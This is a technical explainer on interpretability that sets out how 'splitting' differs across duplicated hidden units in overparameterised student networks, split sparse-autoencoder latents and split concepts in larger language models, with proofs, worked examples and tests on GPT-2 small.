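# Three senses of "splitting" in interpretability: duplicated neurons, split sparse-autoencoder features and split concepts

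## What grows and what divides in each of the three cases

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts, looking for parts that each do one describable job. They say that a part "splits" when they find several parts where they had seen one, and they use the word for three different situations. A network with more hidden units than its task needs can contain several copies of one unit. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's activity into simpler pieces, can replace one piece with several narrower ones when it has more pieces to work with. A large language model can have several fine-grained detectors where a smaller model has one coarse detector.

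The practical worry in all three cases is that a description of a part may not hold after the network size, the tool or the random starting point changes. How far it should hold depends on what grew.

### Hidden units, directions and superposition

The simplest network with a hidden layer takes a list of input numbers x and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Each of the m terms is one hidden unit, or neuron, so m is the width of the layer. The incoming weights w set how strongly each input counts, the bias b shifts the total up or down, the activation function σ turns the total into the unit's value, and the outgoing weights a set how much that value contributes to each output. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula without a separate bias, because the weight on an extra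 input that always equals 1 serves as the bias.

A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary in input space and increases linearly on the other. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The unit's boundary and the side on which it is active therefore matter more than the length of its incoming weight vector, which the outgoing weights can compensate for.

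The activation vector is the list of values that the network's m units take on one input. It is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) work from the hypothesis that networks represent features of the input, such as "this text is French", as directions. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

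Many units in a network respond to several unrelated things. If each feature had its own unit, the feature directions would be the axes, and a researcher could read the network unit by unit. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has hidden units. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up traces of others. This interference does little damage if the features are rarely present together.

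A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives about the smallest possible example of superposition. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are present, in which case h is zero and neither is recovered. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², which is tiny for rare features. Besides overlap, the survey's definition of superposition requires that one decoding procedure recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

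Duplicated units come from a surplus of units, whereas superposition comes from a shortage.

### Sparse autoencoders

Under superposition the axes of the activation space do not line up with the features, and a researcher has to find the feature directions some other way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate model for doing this. The researcher freezes the network, collects a large number of its activation vectors h, and trains the SAE to rebuild each one from a few elements of a learned dictionary. In the notation used here, the version that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out comes to three lines:

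z = σ(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(z)

The encoder, on the top line, turns the activation vector h into a list z with one entry for each dictionary element. Most entries should be zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by that element's direction, a column of the matrix D, and sums the results to give the reconstruction ĥ. The letters e and d are biases. In the loss, the squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error, S(z) is a penalty that grows as z becomes less sparse, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Some versions add a term to revive elements that have stopped activating.

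A common choice for S(z) is the sum of the entries of z. If nothing else constrains the SAE, halving every entry of z and doubling every column of D halves this penalty without changing the reconstruction. This is the same rescaling freedom that ReLU units have, and SAE designers prevent it by forcing each decoder direction to have length 1. A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty because it keeps only the k largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each element and sets the entry to zero below it, and its penalty counts the active elements instead of summing their values.

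Each element of the dictionary is called a latent, and the number of latents is the dictionary width. Shi and colleagues prefer "latent" to "feature" because the question is whether a latent matches any feature of the network. They also distinguish the dictionary width from the unknown number of features in the network. The researcher chooses the width, so an SAE with 16,000 latents is not evidence that the network has 16,000 features.

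Split latents and duplicated units come from different training problems, though they can look alike because an SAE is itself a network with one hidden layer, and its latents are that layer's units. The SAE is trained to reconstruct a network's internal activity, with a penalty or a limit on the latents it activates. Ordinary training judges a network only on its outputs and doesn't penalize extra active units.

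### Three ways of growing

The cleanest setting for duplicated units has two networks in it. A fixed "teacher" supplies the target outputs, and a "student" learns to reproduce them. The student is overparameterised if it has more hidden units than the smallest network that computes the teacher's function. Suppose the teacher has one input and contains the unit 6·ReLU(x − 1). A student with a unit to spare can use two:

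6·ReLU(x − 1) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(2x − 2)

Both student units switch on at x = 1. The second has twice the incoming weight and twice the bias of the first, and together they compute what a single unit would. With many inputs, one copy's incoming weight vector is a multiple of the other's, and the biases stand in the same ratio. For ReLU the multiple has to be positive, because a negative one would make the unit active on the wrong side of the boundary. The copies are therefore active on exactly the same inputs. They divide only a contribution to the output, and they could divide it in infinitely many other proportions. Surplus units can also contribute nothing, either because their outgoing weights are zero or because several of them cancel, and theorems on copies establish when these are the only possibilities.

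For split latents, the network stays frozen and the researcher trains a wider SAE on the same activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called the result "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Their best-known example concerns base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as a string of ordinary characters. A narrow SAE had one latent for base64 text, and a wider one had three: one active mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode readable text. Unlike collinear copies, these latents respond to different inputs. Because the network did not change, whatever distinguishes the three was either already present in its activations or came from the way the SAE was trained.

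Split concepts appear when the model itself gets bigger. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined seven language models from one family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and illustrated the idea with capitalised text. A small model might have a single unit for words in capitals, while a larger one could have separate units for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. This was a hypothetical illustration, not a reported measurement. The larger model also computes a different function. It may predict the next word better precisely because it treats an abbreviation differently from a shout, in which case the separate units perform a computation that the small model did not.

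| | Duplicated units | Split latents | Split concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | The number of hidden units in the student | The dictionary width of the SAE | The language model |
| What stays fixed | The target function | The network and its activations | The kind of model and its training text, at best; the function changes |
| What divides | One unit's contribution to the output, among collinear copies | The inputs that one latent covers, among narrower latents | A broad concept, among finer ones with their own representations |
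| What could count as the right answer | The teacher's units, apart from order and scaling | An ideal list of the network's features, if it has one | Human labels, or whatever large enough models reliably represent |

The entries in the bottom row become less certain from left to right. With a teacher network, the right answer is known, provided the teacher has no redundant neurons. Şimşek and colleagues call a network irreducible if all its incoming weight vectors are distinct and none of its outgoing weight vectors is zero. Two neurons with equal incoming weights can be merged by adding their outgoing weights, and a neuron with zero outgoing weights can be removed. They exclude ReLU from this general treatment because they would also have to account for rescaling, which allows two ReLU neurons to be copies without having equal weights.

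A frozen language model comes with no such record. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features which an SAE of unlimited width would return, and that narrower SAEs give a coarser summary of it. On that view, splitting brings an SAE's features closer to the idealised set. Leask and colleagues specified that a "canonical" set would have to be unique, complete (nothing necessary is missing) and atomic (no member breaks down into smaller ones). These requirements are separate, so a wide dictionary could in principle be complete and still contain latents that are combinations of simpler ones.

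The meaning of "feature" is itself unsettled when we compare models of different sizes. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures of cats and cars. The second, a property that people can understand, is too narrow because a network that predicts protein folding might use a chemical structure nobody has recognised yet. They settled loosely on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. This definition also depends on model size. If every larger model replaced a detector for capitals with detectors for abbreviations and shouting, "capitals" might no longer count as a feature.

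### Seed, width and scale stability

A feature is stable if it reappears after some change. Seed stability means that it reappears after retraining with a different random seed, the number that sets such things as the initial weights. Width stability means that it reappears in a wider dictionary trained on the same activations. Scale stability means that it reappears in a larger model.

Seed stability can be tested in all three cases, but what is retrained differs. For duplicated units, the student is retrained against the same teacher, and for split concepts, the whole language model is retrained at the same size. Latents have been tested in two ways. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width trained on the same activations, which isolates the effect of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models from different seeds and fitted an SAE to each, so a latent found in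 only one SAE could reflect a difference between the models or between the SAEs.

Width stability applies only to split latents, because the dictionary grows while the network stays fixed only in that case. Adding hidden units to a student widens a layer, but it also enlarges the network, so it raises a question of scale, restricted to a target function that cannot change. Split concepts raise the same question without that restriction. Split latents raise it only when someone introduces a second model. If they then read both models through SAEs, dictionary width becomes a confounder, since a concept may look split because the second SAE had spare latents.

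All of this requires a way to tell when a feature has reappeared. Teacher and student receive the same inputs, so their incoming weight vectors are directly comparable. Two SAEs trained on the same activations also share a space, and Leask and colleagues match their latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two separately trained language models share no axes, and if their sizes differ, their activation vectors may have different numbers of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues therefore compared their pair of models by running both on the same text and correlating the latents' activations.

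Gurnee and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a labelled property of the text from at most k hidden units, and compared the results across model sizes. The results depend a good deal on the label. With the label "in capitals", a probe does well at k = 1 on a model that has one broad detector, but needs k = 3 to do as well on a model with separate detectors for abbreviations, constants and shouting, even though the second model draws more distinctions.

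## Theory of surplus hidden units: why they must be copies or cancel out

If a student has more hidden units than its teacher but reproduces the teacher exactly, it can use the extra units in only a few ways.

### One unit fitted by two

Let the teacher be f(x) = ReLU(x), where x is a single number, and let the student be

ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

with no biases and with both outgoing weights fixed at 1. For negative x the target is zero. Neither student unit can output a negative number, so neither can cancel the other, and both must output zero there. That rules out negative weights, because a unit with a negative weight is active when x is negative. For positive x the student computes (w₁ + w₂)x, which equals x only if w₁ + w₂ = 1.

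The perfect students therefore form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the plane of possible weights. At either end, one unit produces the entire output and the other has weight zero. Between the ends, the two units are collinear copies.

The starting weights, not the teacher, determine where on the segment a student ends up. While both weights are positive, the mean squared error is a constant times (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which depends only on their sum. Gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and their difference stays constant. A student that starts at (0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.4, 0.6), and one that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3).

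If training can also change the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂, two units with positive incoming weights fit the teacher whenever a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ = 1. One unit's contribution can then be negative. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 fit the teacher as well as two contributions of ½.

### Smooth activation functions

Şimşek and colleagues generalised this to a teacher with r units and a student with m, for networks with one hidden layer. They sort the student's units into groups that have the same incoming weight vector, and describe two kinds of group:

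- Each teacher unit has a group of one or more copies. The copies have the teacher unit's incoming weights, and their outgoing weights sum to the teacher unit's outgoing weights.
- Any remaining group can have any incoming weights at all, but its outgoing weights sum to zero. A group of this kind may consist of a single unit with zero outgoing weights.

Every student built this way computes the teacher's function, since merging the units in each group gives back the teacher. The set of all such students is a union of affine subspaces, which are flat sets such as lines and planes that need not pass through the origin. With two teacher units and three student units, there are 12 subspaces. In six of them, one for each ordering of the three units, the extra unit has zero outgoing weights. In the other six, the extra unit copies one of the two teacher units, and each choice allows three distinct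 orders. With three teacher units and four student units, there are 24 subspaces with a zero-contribution unit and 36 with a copy, 60 in all.

These pieces are connected. When the spare unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect, so they can change freely until they equal those of a useful unit. The two units are then copies, and the outgoing weights can shift gradually from the useful unit to the spare one. Once the shift is complete, the originally useful unit is the spare, and its incoming weights can change freely. The two units have swapped roles, and the error has stayed at zero throughout. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so one surplus unit is enough to connect all the perfect solutions. A student with no surplus units has r! isolated solutions, one for each order of its units.

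The construction so far produces perfect students. Showing that there are no others is harder, and Şimşek and colleagues prove it only under further conditions. The smallest perfect network must be unique apart from the order of its units. The inputs must cover the whole input space. Treating a bias as the weight on an input that always equals 1 breaks this condition, so the theorem strictly covers only units without biases. The activation function σ must be infinitely differentiable and non-zero at zero, and infinitely many of its even-order derivatives and infinitely many of its odd-order derivatives must be non-zero at zero.

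The last condition looks odd until one sees the proof. Subtract the teacher from a perfect student, and merge units with equal incoming weights. What remains is a sum of units with distinct incoming weights that equals zero for every input, and the task is to show that every outgoing weight in it is zero. Now move the input along a line through the origin, at position t, choosing the line so that no two units have the same slope β along it. The sum becomes a₁σ(β₁t) + a₂σ(β₂t) + …, which is constant, so its nth derivative at t = 0 must vanish:

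(a₁β₁ⁿ + a₂β₂ⁿ + …) · σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) = 0

For large n, the term with the largest |β| would outweigh all the others combined unless its coefficient a were zero, so a must be zero. We can then remove that term and repeat the argument with the next largest. The one obstacle is a pair of slopes β and −β, which tie for the largest absolute value. Their terms can cancel in the even derivatives or in the odd ones, but not in both, which is why the theorem requires infinitely many non-zero derivatives of each kind.

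Most familiar activation functions fail this condition. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so two units with opposite incoming weights and equal outgoing weights cancel each other without being copies. For the sigmoid, σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so such a pair gives a constant. For softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), the identity is softplus(z) − softplus(−z) = z. Softplus plus a rescaled sigmoid does meet the condition, but it is chosen only for that purpose. Şimşek and colleagues worked out the extra solutions for tanh, sigmoid and softplus, and argue that adding them makes the list complete again. A unit's incoming weight vector then lies on the same line through the origin as that of some teacher unit, possibly pointing the opposite way, or the unit belongs to a set that cancels.

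### ReLU networks and their bends

The proof above doesn't work for ReLU, which has no derivative at zero, but ReLU networks allow a more visual argument. A ReLU unit's boundary is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0. It is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The network's output is linear away from these boundaries and bends at them. Crossing a boundary towards the unit's active side changes the slope of the output by a‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the incoming weight vector.

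If two networks compute the same function on the whole input space, they must bend in the same places and by the same amounts. Take a teacher that has no superfluous units and no two units with the same boundary. Then for every boundary,

the sum of a‖w‖ over the student units on it = the teacher unit's a‖w‖, or zero if the teacher has no unit there

A unit that shares its boundary with no other unit must therefore fully account for one teacher unit. Any surplus unit either has zero incoming or zero outgoing weights, or shares its boundary with another unit. This is the ReLU counterpart of the grouping above, with a‖w‖ replacing a because of the rescaling freedom.

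In *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, Tian (2020) reached similar conclusions without assuming a perfect fit. He assumed instead that training has converged so completely that the gradient is zero on every batch of inputs from some open region around the origin. The result also requires that every teacher boundary pass through this region and that no two teacher units be collinear.

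In Tian's argument, a student ReLU unit k receives a gradient only from inputs on which it is active. On those inputs, a zero gradient means that a weighted sum of all the teacher and student units equals zero, where the weight on teacher unit j is the inner product of the outgoing weights of k and j. Tian calls k an "observer" of j if j's boundary runs through the region where k is active. Near a point on that part of j's boundary that lies on no other boundary, every other unit is linear, and no combination of linear functions can cancel j's bend. So if the weight on j is not zero, some student unit must share j's boundary, which is Tian's Theorem 1. The theorem relies on the linear independence of ReLU units with different boundaries, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero only if all the weights are zero.

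Theorem 2 applies the same reasoning to student units that match no teacher unit. When several of these units share a boundary, their outgoing weight vectors, each multiplied by the length of its unit's incoming weight vector, sum to zero. A unit alone on its boundary therefore has zero outgoing weights. The theorem requires as many observers as the network has outputs, with linearly independent outgoing weights, because a single observer might not reveal a discrepancy in some of the outputs.

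### Units that face the wrong way

It is tempting to summarise all this as "zero or collinear copy". For ReLU that is not quite right, because of the identity

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

As z increases through zero, the slope of ReLU(z) rises from 0 to 1 and the slope of ReLU(−z) rises from −1 to 0. Both slopes rise by 1, so a unit and its reversal bend the output in the same place by the same amount. Matching all the bends therefore does not determine on which side of its bend each unit is active.

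This causes a small problem in Tian's proof. He claims in one lemma that units are linearly independent if none is a *positive* multiple of another. The identity is a counterexample, because ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and the linear function x add up to zero with non-zero weights. Letting "collinear" include negative multiples fixes this. Theorem 1 then guarantees a student unit with the same boundary as the teacher unit, though it may be active on the opposite side.

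Reversing a unit changes a student's output by a linear function, so a student can reverse units only if these changes cancel. They can cancel even without surplus units. Suppose a teacher has two inputs and three equal units whose incoming weight vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ have length 1 and lie 120° apart, so they sum to zero. Reversing all three units changes the output by −(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·x, which is zero, so the reversed network computes the same function, even though each of its units points 60° away from the nearest teacher unit.

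Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, observe that a ReLU student with zero error may contain a unit that matches no teacher direction. In their setting all outgoing weights are non-negative, so the bends of two units can never cancel, and such a unit can only be a reversed teacher unit. To avoid this, they replace ReLU with the absolute value, for which a unit and its reversal are the same, and prove that every unit in a student with zero error matches a teacher unit up to sign. This result also depends on the non-negative weights, because without them two units could point in any direction and cancel each other.

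Surplus units make reversal much easier, since they can supply the missing linear function. For the teacher ReLU(x), consider the student

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(5 − x) + 5

in which the final 5 is an output bias. The middle two units add up to x − 5, so the whole expression is ReLU(−x) + x, which is ReLU(x). This is a perfect student with three units, and none of them is a copy of the teacher's only unit. Nor do the two surplus units cancel. They jointly contribute x − 5, and the fit collapses without them. The number 5 is arbitrary as well: the pair could sit on any boundary, with the output bias adjusted to suit.

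*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the possibilities for units with biases and a wider range of activation functions. Its key observation is that an activation function allows reversal if it is the sum of a linear function and an even one, meaning one that takes the same value at z and −z. ReLU is an example, because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Softplus, GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, also have this form.

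| Type of unit or group | Weights | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | A teacher unit's incoming weights and bias | The teacher unit's contribution |
| Zero | Any incoming weights and bias, shared by the group; outgoing weights sum to zero | None |
| Constant | Zero incoming weights | A fixed amount, which a bias or another constant unit offsets |
| Linear | Units facing both ways on one boundary; outgoing weights sum to zero | A linear function, which other units must need or offset |
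| Linear duplicate | Units facing both ways on a teacher unit's boundary | The teacher unit's contribution plus a linear mismatch, which other units correct |
| Off-bound | A boundary outside the range of the inputs | Often constant or linear over the whole range |

For ReLU units whose weight vectors differ in length, the sums in the table use a‖w‖ instead of a. Martinelli and colleagues conclude that the teacher's units can be recovered from a perfect student up to their order and, depending on the activation function, a sign or scaling factor.

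Under the theorems, a "zero" group has no joint effect on the output, but its members can still have large weights. For example, two units with equal incoming weights and outgoing weights of +50 and −50 cancel out, yet each is active on as many inputs as any other unit. Removing only one of them would badly distort the output, so anyone who inspects a trained network by deleting units one at a time would rate both as important.

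A student can also contain copies without having found the teacher. Şimşek and colleagues show this with a network that has too few units and has stopped at an imperfect solution where the gradient is zero. If some of its units are copied and each one's outgoing weights are divided among its copies in any proportions, the gradient of the enlarged network is also zero. Training can therefore nearly stop when the student has duplicated units but no counterpart for some teacher unit. Their formulas also give a rough estimate of the odds of reaching such a point. For a teacher with 100 units and a student with 101, each such stopping point of a 99-unit network gives rise to about 24 times as many flat pieces as there are pieces of perfect solutions. For students far wider than the teacher, the perfect solutions outnumber the imperfect ones that arise in this way.

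### Bounded inputs and deeper layers

The bend argument assumed that the two networks agree everywhere. Real inputs have a limited range, and a ReLU unit whose boundary lies outside that range never bends where it matters. If it is inactive on the whole range, its weights are unconstrained apart from having to keep it inactive. If it is active on the whole range, it is simply a linear function, and linear functions can cancel in many more ways than bends can. For inputs between −1 and 1,

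ReLU(x + 2) − 2·ReLU(x + 3) + ReLU(x + 4) = 0

although the three units have three different boundaries and no two are collinear. This is the off-bound case in the catalogue. It is also why Tian requires each teacher boundary to pass through the data: a teacher unit that acts as a linear function on all the available inputs leaves no bend for the student to match.

The conclusion is weaker still when the training set is finite, because the student has to match the teacher only at the training points. Şimşek and colleagues cite a construction in which a ReLU network with surplus units has isolated perfect solutions on a finite dataset, so the solutions may not even be connected.

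In networks with more than one hidden layer, duplicate units can have incoming weight vectors that are not collinear. Suppose the first hidden layer contains two identical copies with output h. In the next layer, a unit with weights 3 and 0 on the two copies computes σ(3h), and so does a unit with weights 1 and 2. Şimşek and colleagues therefore treat incoming weights as equivalent if their totals over each group of copies agree. Comparing weight vectors can miss real copies above the first layer, so comparing the units' activations is safer. Tian's guarantee for networks with several hidden layers covers only the lowest one, and the amount of data it requires can grow exponentially with depth.

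### Near-copies

Exact copies hardly ever occur. Two weight vectors with more than one component are collinear only if their components satisfy an exact equation. The parameter settings that satisfy it have zero volume among all settings, so a network drawn at random from a continuous distribution contains exact copies with probability zero. (The example at the start is an exception because it has one input and no bias, which makes any two positive weights collinear.) Şimşek and colleagues prove a related result for training by idealised gradient descent, with infinitely small steps and a smooth loss. Two units that start out different can approach each other, but they never become identical in both incoming and outgoing weights in finite time.

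The exact theorems therefore describe where training is heading, and separate results have to say how close a network with a small but non-zero error must be. Tian gives one in his Theorem 3, for finite data and one hidden layer. Write K for the total number of teacher and student units, d for the number of inputs and α for the inner product of outgoing weights described above. If the gradient at every training example is at most

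αε / (5K^{3/2}√d)

then some student unit is within ε of the teacher unit. "Within ε" means that the sine of the angle between their incoming weights, scaled to length 1, is at most ε, and that their biases differ by at most ε. The theorem also requires enough examples near the teacher's boundaries and a particular way of adding shifted copies of the data.

This condition is demanding, since with 5 teacher units, 15 student units and 10 inputs, a tolerance of ε = 0.01 requires gradients below about 7 millionths of α. Because the threshold scales with α, which tends to be large for teacher units with large outgoing weights, such a unit is guaranteed a near-copy while the gradient is still fairly large. A weak teacher unit may not have that guarantee until much later. The theorem concerns the units that the student needs and does not bound how far the surplus units are from cancelling.

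Surplus units also make the error a poorer guide to how accurate the copies are. Zhou and colleagues compare one student unit with two, for a teacher with a single absolute-value unit. If a lone student unit is off by a small angle δ, the error is proportional to δ². With two student units, off by δ on opposite sides, the error can be as small as δ³, because the two deviations cancel for every input that lies on the same side of all three units' boundaries. Mistakes remain only in the thin wedge between the boundaries, which contains a share of the inputs proportional to δ, and the squared mistake there is proportional to δ². Ignoring constants, an error of one millionth means a lone unit is within about 0.001 of the right angle, but a pair only within about 0.01. Two near-copies can therefore differ noticeably in a network whose outputs are almost perfect.

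For absolute-value units, non-negative outgoing weights and normally distributed inputs, Zhou and colleagues prove that once the error falls below a threshold, gradient descent reduces it to zero and every student unit converges to the direction of a teacher unit. The threshold depends on the teacher and not on the number of student units. The guaranteed rate is slow, since cutting the error to a tenth may take ten times as many steps.

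Near-collinearity does not by itself make units redundant. Rotating or shifting a unit's incoming weights by a distance δ can change its contribution by as much as |a|·δ·‖x‖, so a tiny difference matters if the outgoing weight is large. For example,

100·ReLU(x + 0.01) − 100·ReLU(x)

consists of two almost identical units with opposite outgoing weights. It looks like a cancelling pair, but it outputs 0 below x = −0.01 and 1 above x = 0. The pair computes a sharp step, which neither unit could produce alone. Before merging two near-copies, a researcher should check that the outgoing weights are moderate, or better, that the network's output barely changes.

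### What a different seed can change

Under the conditions of the exact theorems, if a student is retrained from another seed and again reaches a perfect fit, the line for each needed unit, or for ReLU its boundary, stays the same. The summed contribution of the units on that line or boundary also stays the same, measured by their outgoing weights or, for ReLU, by their total bend. Both are properties of the function the teacher computes.

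The number of copies of a needed unit is arbitrary, as is each copy's share of that unit's contribution, which can even be negative. A needed unit may have one copy in one student and four in another, and the theorems give no reason to treat the difference as meaningful. The incoming weights of a cancelling group are also arbitrary. For ReLU and similar activations, the direction a unit faces can change too, provided that the other units make up the linear difference. Comparing two students unit by unit may therefore show large differences even if they compute the same function, while comparing the totals on each boundary would show none.

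## Theory of wider sparse dictionaries: why features divide

Surplus units in a student network can copy or cancel each other without increasing its loss. An SAE's loss also penalizes activity, so some uses of a spare latent give a lower loss than others.

### The price of activity

When an activation vector is the sum of two perpendicular decoder directions, each of length 1, an SAE with one latent per direction reconstructs it perfectly by giving both latents an activity of 1. The L1 penalty is the sum of the activities, which is 2. The vector has length √2, so a single latent pointing along it can also reconstruct it perfectly, with an activity and penalty of about 1.41. If the two directions are 60° apart, the penalty is 2 with two latents and about 1.73 with one. The single latent has the lower penalty unless the two directions coincide.

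In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for both L1 and TopK. Under TopK, using one active latent instead of two frees a slot for another latent to reduce the error elsewhere. Their comparison assumes equally good reconstruction, which a single latent cannot always achieve, because the direction of a sum depends on the proportions of its parts. If one part is twice as strong as the other on some inputs and half as strong on others, no single latent can reconstruct both mixtures exactly.

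Now suppose the spare latent is an exact copy of an existing one, with the same decoder direction. If the original had an activity of 3, the two can have activities of 1 and 2, or 3 and 0, with the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that activity can move freely among latents with the same direction without changing the loss. The L1 penalty therefore neither encourages nor discourages copies. An L0 penalty, which is based on the number of active latents, counts both copies when they are active at once, and a TopK SAE uses two slots for them. If only one copy is active at a time, the duplication adds no penalty and uses no extra slot.

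Duplication and splitting therefore have different causes, since the penalty rewards splits but never copies.

A spare latent for a combination saves activity only if the separate latents go quiet when it fires. A ReLU encoder can arrange this. If two features are each either 0 or 1, with values x₁ and x₂, the three latents

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

respond to "only the first", "only the second" and "both". Exactly one of them is active whenever a feature is present.

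### Latents that fire only with another latent

Dorrell studies dictionary learning without an encoder. The activities on each input can be any non-negative numbers, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. He asks what must be true of a dictionary if no small change to it can lower the loss.

Suppose the dictionary has a latent for "dog" and another for "labrador", with perpendicular directions p and c. Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador latent is active only when the dog latent is. On a labrador input both have an activity of 1, at a cost of 2. Now tilt the labrador latent slightly towards p, so that it contributes c + εp, and lower the dog latent's activity on labrador inputs to 1 − ε. The sum is still p + c, but the cost is

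(1 − ε) + √(1 + ε²)

which is 1.78 for ε = 0.25, 1.62 for ε = 0.5 and 1.41 for ε = 1. The cost falls the whole way, and at ε = 1 the dog latent is silent on labradors. This is absorption. The general latent has come to mean "a dog, but not a labrador". Jin and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short", and other researchers have measured the effect in many language-model SAEs.

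The change works because the labrador latent never fires alone. If it did, its tilted direction would add an unwanted bit of p on those inputs, and the dog latent's activity could not go below zero to remove it. The SAE could instead raise the dog latent's activity by a small constant on every input and subtract the constant through the decoder bias, but it would then pay for that activity everywhere. Setting this cost against the saving gives Dorrell's condition for two latents. If θ is the angle between their directions, the pair can be stable only if

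1 − cos θ ≤ (child's largest activity while the parent is off) / (child's mean activity over all inputs)

If a child never fires alone, the right-hand side is zero, so cos θ must be 1 and the two directions must coincide. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a parent and a strictly nested child as separate latents, whatever the angle between them.

There is also a lower bound, which uses the child's smallest activity while the parent is off instead of its largest. It matters for two latents that are never off together, which are unstable if their directions are close. In a whole dictionary, the cosines between one latent and all the others must satisfy a joint version of these bounds. Dorrell scales each latent's activity by its mean and takes the inputs on which the chosen latent is off. The point whose coordinates are 1 − cos θ for each of the other latents must lie in the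 convex hull of their scaled activities on those inputs, which means it must equal some weighted average of those activities.

A wider dictionary can also satisfy the condition by splitting, which means dropping the dog latent and giving each breed its own latent. The breed latents are mutually exclusive, so each one reaches its full strength while the others are off. Dorrell proves that such a set is stable if its directions are perpendicular and some inputs activate none of its latents. If about half of all inputs activate none of them, the set is stable whatever the angles between its directions. He regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the other breeds".

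If a dictionary is too narrow to have a labrador latent, its dog latent can't be a pure dog direction. Dorrell derives a second condition, on what an optimal dictionary may leave out of its reconstruction. The labrador feature doesn't meet this condition because it is absent whenever "dog" is absent, so the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. The broad latent of a narrow SAE can therefore be a blend of the parent feature and its most common children, and a wider SAE may be dividing something that was not a clean feature.

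Split latents are therefore weak evidence about whether a network represents hierarchies. Even if a network had one direction for base64 text in general and others for its varieties, an optimal dictionary would still break up the hierarchy.

The result depends on the penalty. Jin and colleagues propose an additional penalty that takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activity over a batch of inputs. Suppose a batch contains 100 dogs, 4 of them labradors. The L1 penalty is 104 for separate dog and labrador latents and 101.7 for the absorbed pair, so absorption has the lower penalty. Under the batch penalty, the figures are √100 + √4 = 12 and √96 + √8 ≈ 12.6, so absorption has the higher penalty. This reversal is not guaranteed for every pair, but on trained SAEs with 65,536 latents, Jin and colleagues found that their condition for it held in 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs.

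The word "absorption" has a second, nearly opposite use. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, applies it to children that collapse into one shared parent direction. With k children active at once, and α measuring how far they differ from the shared direction, Zhang finds that a parent latent alone is cheaper than separate child latents once the L0 penalty weight exceeds

α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and approaches 0.25 as the number of active children grows, so a strong penalty can merge children that often occur together. When only one child is active (k = 1), there is no threshold, because the child uses one latent whether or not the children are merged, and the parent direction reconstructs it less accurately. Merging breeds that never occur together therefore does not lower the loss.

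### Tests on synthetic data and GPT-2 small

Dorrell first tested the condition by training dictionaries of two latents on three artificial datasets. The two sparse features varied independently in the first, were never off together in the second, and were strongly correlated but went on and off together in the third. He varied the angle between the feature directions and measured how much each latent mixed the two features. The condition predicts that independent features are stable at every angle, that features never off together are unstable when their directions are close, and that correlated features can still be stable. Substantial mixing appeared only where the condition predicted it.

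He then examined an SAE with 24,576 latents, which other researchers had trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using web pages from the OpenWebText collection. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of a sample of about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same collection. None of their roughly 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition, and neither did any of the 77 million pairs at a cutoff of 0.2%. Dorrell also tested each of the 25 latents closest to failing against up to 100 others at once, and none failed.

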